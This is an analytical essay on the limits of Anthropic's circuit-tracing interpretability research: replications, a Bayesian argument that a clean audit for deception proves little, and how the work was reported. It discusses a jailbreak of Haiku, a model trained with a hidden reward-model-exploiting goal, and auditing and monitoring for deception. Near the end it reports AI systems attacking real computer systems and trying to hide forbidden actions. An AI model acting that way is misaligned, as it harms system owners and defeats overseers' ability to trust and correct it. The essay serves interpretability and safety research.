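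The jailbreak raised a similar question about why Haiku didn't refuse sooner. The graphs traced its first few harmful words to copying and grammar but did not explain the missing refusal, so Lindsey and colleagues had to search by hand for inactive or barely active features. They came to suspect that the model had identified the dangerous subject without recognizing that the user was asking for instructions about it. When they activated a feature for that specific request, at ten times its later level, Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features for the subject in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. The hypothesis is plausible and the test supports it, but it came mostly from the researchers' own work rather than from the graph.

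### Features that are narrower than their labels

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found responded to only some of the prompts, perhaps because it represents a particular kind of context in which the word comes up. Many of the diagrams contain groups of features with labels such as "say a capital", which may therefore wrongly suggest that the model has one unit for each job.

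Larger transcoders make this worse, because their features tend to be more specific. Smaller ones have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. A narrow feature can also represent some of the cases a broader one would otherwise cover, leaving the broader one as something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

Grouping features by hand makes a single diagram readable, but it doesn't help much to show whether a mechanism generalizes. Two prompts may use the same mechanism through different features, and comparing their graphs would then not reveal the connection, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalization they find as a lower bound. The feature labels add uncertainty too. Even when studying how the model adds numbers, the researchers struggled to tell features that respond to only a few inputs from features that only seem to because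 those inputs are common in the data.

Researchers might also reach general claims through the transcoder, because some connections between its features don't depend on the prompt. In principle, they could read mechanisms directly from the weights of these connections. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many have strong weights between them that never affect the model because the features are never active together. In the 18-layer model, some of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature were to features for peptides, oil refining and electric cars. When Ameisen and colleagues adjusted the weights for how often features are active together, more sensible connections appeared, such as billiards and Sudoku. But this adjustment handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time. The approach worked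 well for addition and gave some results for refusals, but the researchers mostly found these global connections hard to understand, which is one reason so many of their claims concern single prompts.

### Why a clean audit proves little

All of these gaps affect the use Lindsey and colleagues most hope for, inspecting a model for deception or hidden goals. Such an inspection could be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But they write that finding nothing would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the idea that the model is dangerous.

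A simple calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability, before the inspection, that a model is dangerous, and let $d$ be the chance that the inspection would reveal the danger if it existed. Assuming that a safe model always passes,

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the inspection catches 95% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If it catches only 30%, the probability falls only to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative. The researchers' "quarter" is not an estimate of $d$, because it concerns prompts they chose to study, not dangerous models. The true value of $d$ could easily be lower if dangerous behavior mostly appears in long or unusual prompts, where the method is weakest.

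Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They expected features for these biases to be active only when relevant, but the features were active whenever the text had the form of a conversation between a human and an assistant. Suppressing the features reduced the biased behavior. In one test, the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. The researchers suggest that looking for features tied to the conversation format could be a promising way to audit models.

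The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the hidden goal. An auditor who didn't would have to pick out the relevant features from all the others active in a conversation. Even knowing the goal, the researchers could explain only part of the behavior through the goal features. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which reflected one of the biases it had learned in training. The path through the goal features was quite weak. Stronger paths ran through ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, whose labels would not have concerned an auditor.

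## How other researchers responded, and whether candour prevents overselling

Within months of publication, other groups had rebuilt Anthropic's method and encountered its limitations themselves. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode pooled their results in the *Circuits Research Landscape*. Several of them had also worked on the original papers, so this wasn't a fully independent check. But EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own software for making attribution graphs, and users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

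### What held up in other models

The Dallas example replicated in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. On a similar prompt, Gemma activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. Its graph also contained shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku's had. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark the end of a clause and help the model choose between two readings of "Because the suspect changed the file". Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

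The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. Sometimes the researchers couldn't tell a mechanism from an artifact. For example, to rhyme with "bent", models seemed to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", alongside features for "-ent" itself. The models may really combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces.

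Of the three limitations the group singled out, the most interesting is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this structure. They contain "lookup table" features instead, each for particular combinations of inputs. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its arrangement, so a transcoder can break a curve into unconnected points and still reproduce the right outputs. Anthropic's account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 relies on lookup features, which may be part of the model's own computation or may result from the transcoder breaking up a helix.

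The second limitation is that a graph is an "execution trace", like a log of one run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The third is that error nodes are often so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits.

The group's open questions overlap heavily with the failures Anthropic listed in March, including those involving long prompts and suppressed features. This overlap is decent evidence that the March list was accurate and that other researchers could work from it.

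They also tried an obvious repair, training a GPT-2 transcoder further so that the replacement model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions (zero when they are identical) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Reporting only the KL divergence would have made the change look like an improvement.

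### A task with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuits in Haiku, so its graphs can't be checked against them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* instead uses a task that other researchers had partly reverse-engineered in 2023, in which GPT-2 Small must continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

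Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2, made a graph for that one prompt, and then measured what its most influential features did for about 100 starting years. The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but the results were messier. One feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. Another favored small numbers, which is the wrong direction. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

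In ordinary text, the highest-ranked feature for the answer "18" was active before the larger years in a passage, including one in Roman numerals, so it seemed to compare dates. But when the researchers measured its direct effect on the answer, it mostly promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could favor 62 even after 1790. Goodfire still groups it with the "greater-than" features, but describes the mismatch in a limitations section and says the reason is unclear.

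The narrow features look a lot like shattering. But the researchers also picked them from a single prompt, and they suggest that combining results from many prompts, as the 2023 study did, might have produced a cleaner circuit.

### Why an attribution graph isn't a full explanation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They think a full explanation of a network should be an algorithm that one could run in its place. An attribution graph isn't such an algorithm, because it records how strongly one node influenced another on a given prompt but not the rule that turns the first into the second. Nobody can compute the model's output from the graph without going back to the model. They make this point about their own graphs and call their explanations incomplete, but it also applies to Anthropic's graphs, which take their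 attention patterns and error corrections from the original model.

Their method splits up the model's weights instead of imitating its layers. They decomposed a small model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 simple pieces, of which around 205 matter at an average token. They then asked what would stop such a decomposition from being a fake. Suppose someone invents a separate set of weights $\theta_x$ for every input $x$, chosen so that

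$$f(x \mid \theta_x) = f(x \mid \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's real weights. This reproduces every output and explains nothing, since its inventor never had to look inside the model. To rule it out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the pieces that don't matter on an input can be removed in any combination without changing the output. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the pieces that matter on inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, it follows that

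$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big)$$

and likewise for $x_2$. Explanations of single prompts can then add up to an explanation of the model, which is what execution traces lack.

Their decomposition meets this requirement only partly. They searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. They write that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, although they also argue that perfect robustness would be too much to ask. A result like this is more useful than a sentence admitting that the method is imperfect, because it shows how much searching it takes to make the explanation fail.

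### What reached the public

These researchers had read the 2025 papers closely. Other people were more likely to learn about the work from Anthropic's announcement, which Jermyn, an Anthropic researcher, also posted to online forums on the day of publication. The announcement presents the main findings, then a paragraph on the limitations, then a longer discussion of the case studies.

| Subject | In the papers | In the announcement |
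|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | A two-step route and a direct shortcut | Claude combines two facts and doesn't repeat a memorized answer |
| Rhymes | Features for planned words in about half the poems investigated | Claude plans many words ahead |
| Success rate | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | No figure |
| Share of the computation explained | A small fraction, even in successful cases | A fraction, even on short and simple prompts |

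So the general caveat was repeated, but the specific ones were omitted. That is a loss, because the specific caveats are the ones that would change what a reader believes about a particular finding. A reader can accept that the method captures only a fraction of the computation and still think that Haiku always plans its rhymes.

The early comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, were mostly about the findings. One commenter felt that the work came closer than anything before it to understanding a model's computations, rather than collecting cool-looking patterns. Another suggested that Claude's faked reasoning on a math problem is a special case of the planning it does for rhymes. The idea is interesting, but it generalizes from a couple of examples that show only that such behavior can occur.

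Ameisen and colleagues had tested how well Claude could match text examples to features, and a third commenter found the error rate of around 10% slightly concerning. Publishing the rate had at least given readers a specific figure to object to. The commenter also wanted to see the method tried where there was more outside evidence to check it against, such as in hard auditing games, in which researchers plant a secret in a model for others to find.

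Hack summarized the biology paper in *LLMs are not the black box you were promised*, a headline that the paper's authors would have had trouble defending. *Watch a Language Model Think*, a page on a personal website, did pass on the caveat about a quarter of the prompts, but it said that the tools "only work on about 25% of prompts", with the rest too tangled to follow. This wording makes a rough impression look like a measured property of the software. Two web pages don't establish what the public believes, but the second does show that a caveat can lose its meaning when it is repeated.

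### The 2024 dispute over headlines

In May 2024, ten months before the circuit-tracing papers, Anthropic published a paper on finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders. The same day, Stephen Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, praised its "brilliant experiments" but accused Anthropic of overselling them. He objected to headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and complained that the paper relied on cherry-picked examples and left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, including the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. He had begun to wonder whether the research was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work.

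The technical sections of the paper, which appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, were more carefully worded than its headlines. Anthropic's researchers say a sparse autoencoder provides an "approximate decomposition" of the model's activity.

Casper had made ten predictions about the paper in advance. An achievement to which he had given probability $p$ earned $1-p$ points if it happened and lost $p$ points if it didn't. The total is therefore the number of achievements minus the number he expected:

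$$\text{score} = N - \sum_i p_i = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

The paper fell short of his expectations by less than one item in ten, and he criticises Anthropic much more for how it presented the work.

He blamed that presentation for a viral claim that interpretability would be solved, and for a policy memo that treated it as already solved. The memo came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had told the UK parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem. The firm made the same claim in a letter to President Biden. John Carmack, a programmer who signed the letter, later said he hadn't proofread it and admitted that the claim was false.

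One commenter replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that interpretability was far from solved, so the error was the firm's. Another thought the firm was lying rather than misled. Casper called these points basically fair and agreed that the researchers do a good job of noting what remains to be done. But he still thought one had to ask where the misconception came from, and expected the headline claims had contributed. Another suggestion was that researchers write defensively, so that hostile readers have less to misuse, though this might take more effort than it's worth.

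There is little evidence that Anthropic caused the misconception. Casper's post appeared on the same day as the paper and already mentions the memo, so at most Anthropic's earlier publicity was to blame. A firm arguing against AI safety advocates also had its own reasons to call the problem solved. But Casper's weaker point still holds, because people quote headlines and a limitations section doesn't change them.

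### Caveats and stronger tests

Casper asked not only for careful wording but also for experiments that start from a task chosen in advance and compare the new method with existing ones. The 2025 papers state that their examples are a biased sample of successes. This disclosure answers any charge of concealment, but it doesn't show that circuit tracing beats simpler methods at any practical task.

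In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues were still asking what objectively checkable tasks could measure understanding. They proposed a benchmark of auditing games, and suggested timing how long researchers using different tools take to get from a strange new behavior to a correct explanation of it. They also asked which applications need explanations as detailed as attribution graphs provide.

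Bushnaq and colleagues came closer to what Casper had asked for. They edited one piece of their small model by hand to change which emoticons it predicts, then compared the result with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model with less compute. They acknowledge a performance gap between their edit and LoRA, and write that "the example is cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. Readers learn more from the comparison than from this admission, but they need both, because even a fair comparison is weak evidence about other tasks if the researchers picked a favorable one.

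### Specific and routine disclosure

Candour about limits predates the circuit-tracing papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat its results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Two and a half years later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) made the same request, word for word, when they presented an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers in *Circuits Updates*.

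The request is sensible, but the same sentence introduces every update, so readers can't use it to tell which result is shaky. Goodfire's account of its mismatched feature and the robustness figures from Bushnaq and colleagues do help readers identify shaky results. In both, later researchers report specific failures of their own methods, though neither shows that they learned to do so from Anthropic.

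Not everyone thinks the field needs more candour about limitations. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap song about a mock feud between two camps of interpretability researchers, includes a note on how much "hand-wringing" they do over methods and minor setbacks.

### The turn away from complete explanations

In the August 2025 report, Lindsey, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire wrote that the field's "microscopes" were imperfect but already good enough to answer many important questions, and they wanted researchers to put more effort into using them. Nanda's team soon did so. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well.

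Anthropic's team announced its own shift a year later. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, which fits what the 2025 papers said about how little they could explain. But most of his reasons for the shift concern new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

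The shift therefore doesn't show that the limits stated in 2025 couldn't be overcome, or that stating them led the team to change course. A team with a better method might have made the same choice under the same pressure. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Lindsey cautions that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
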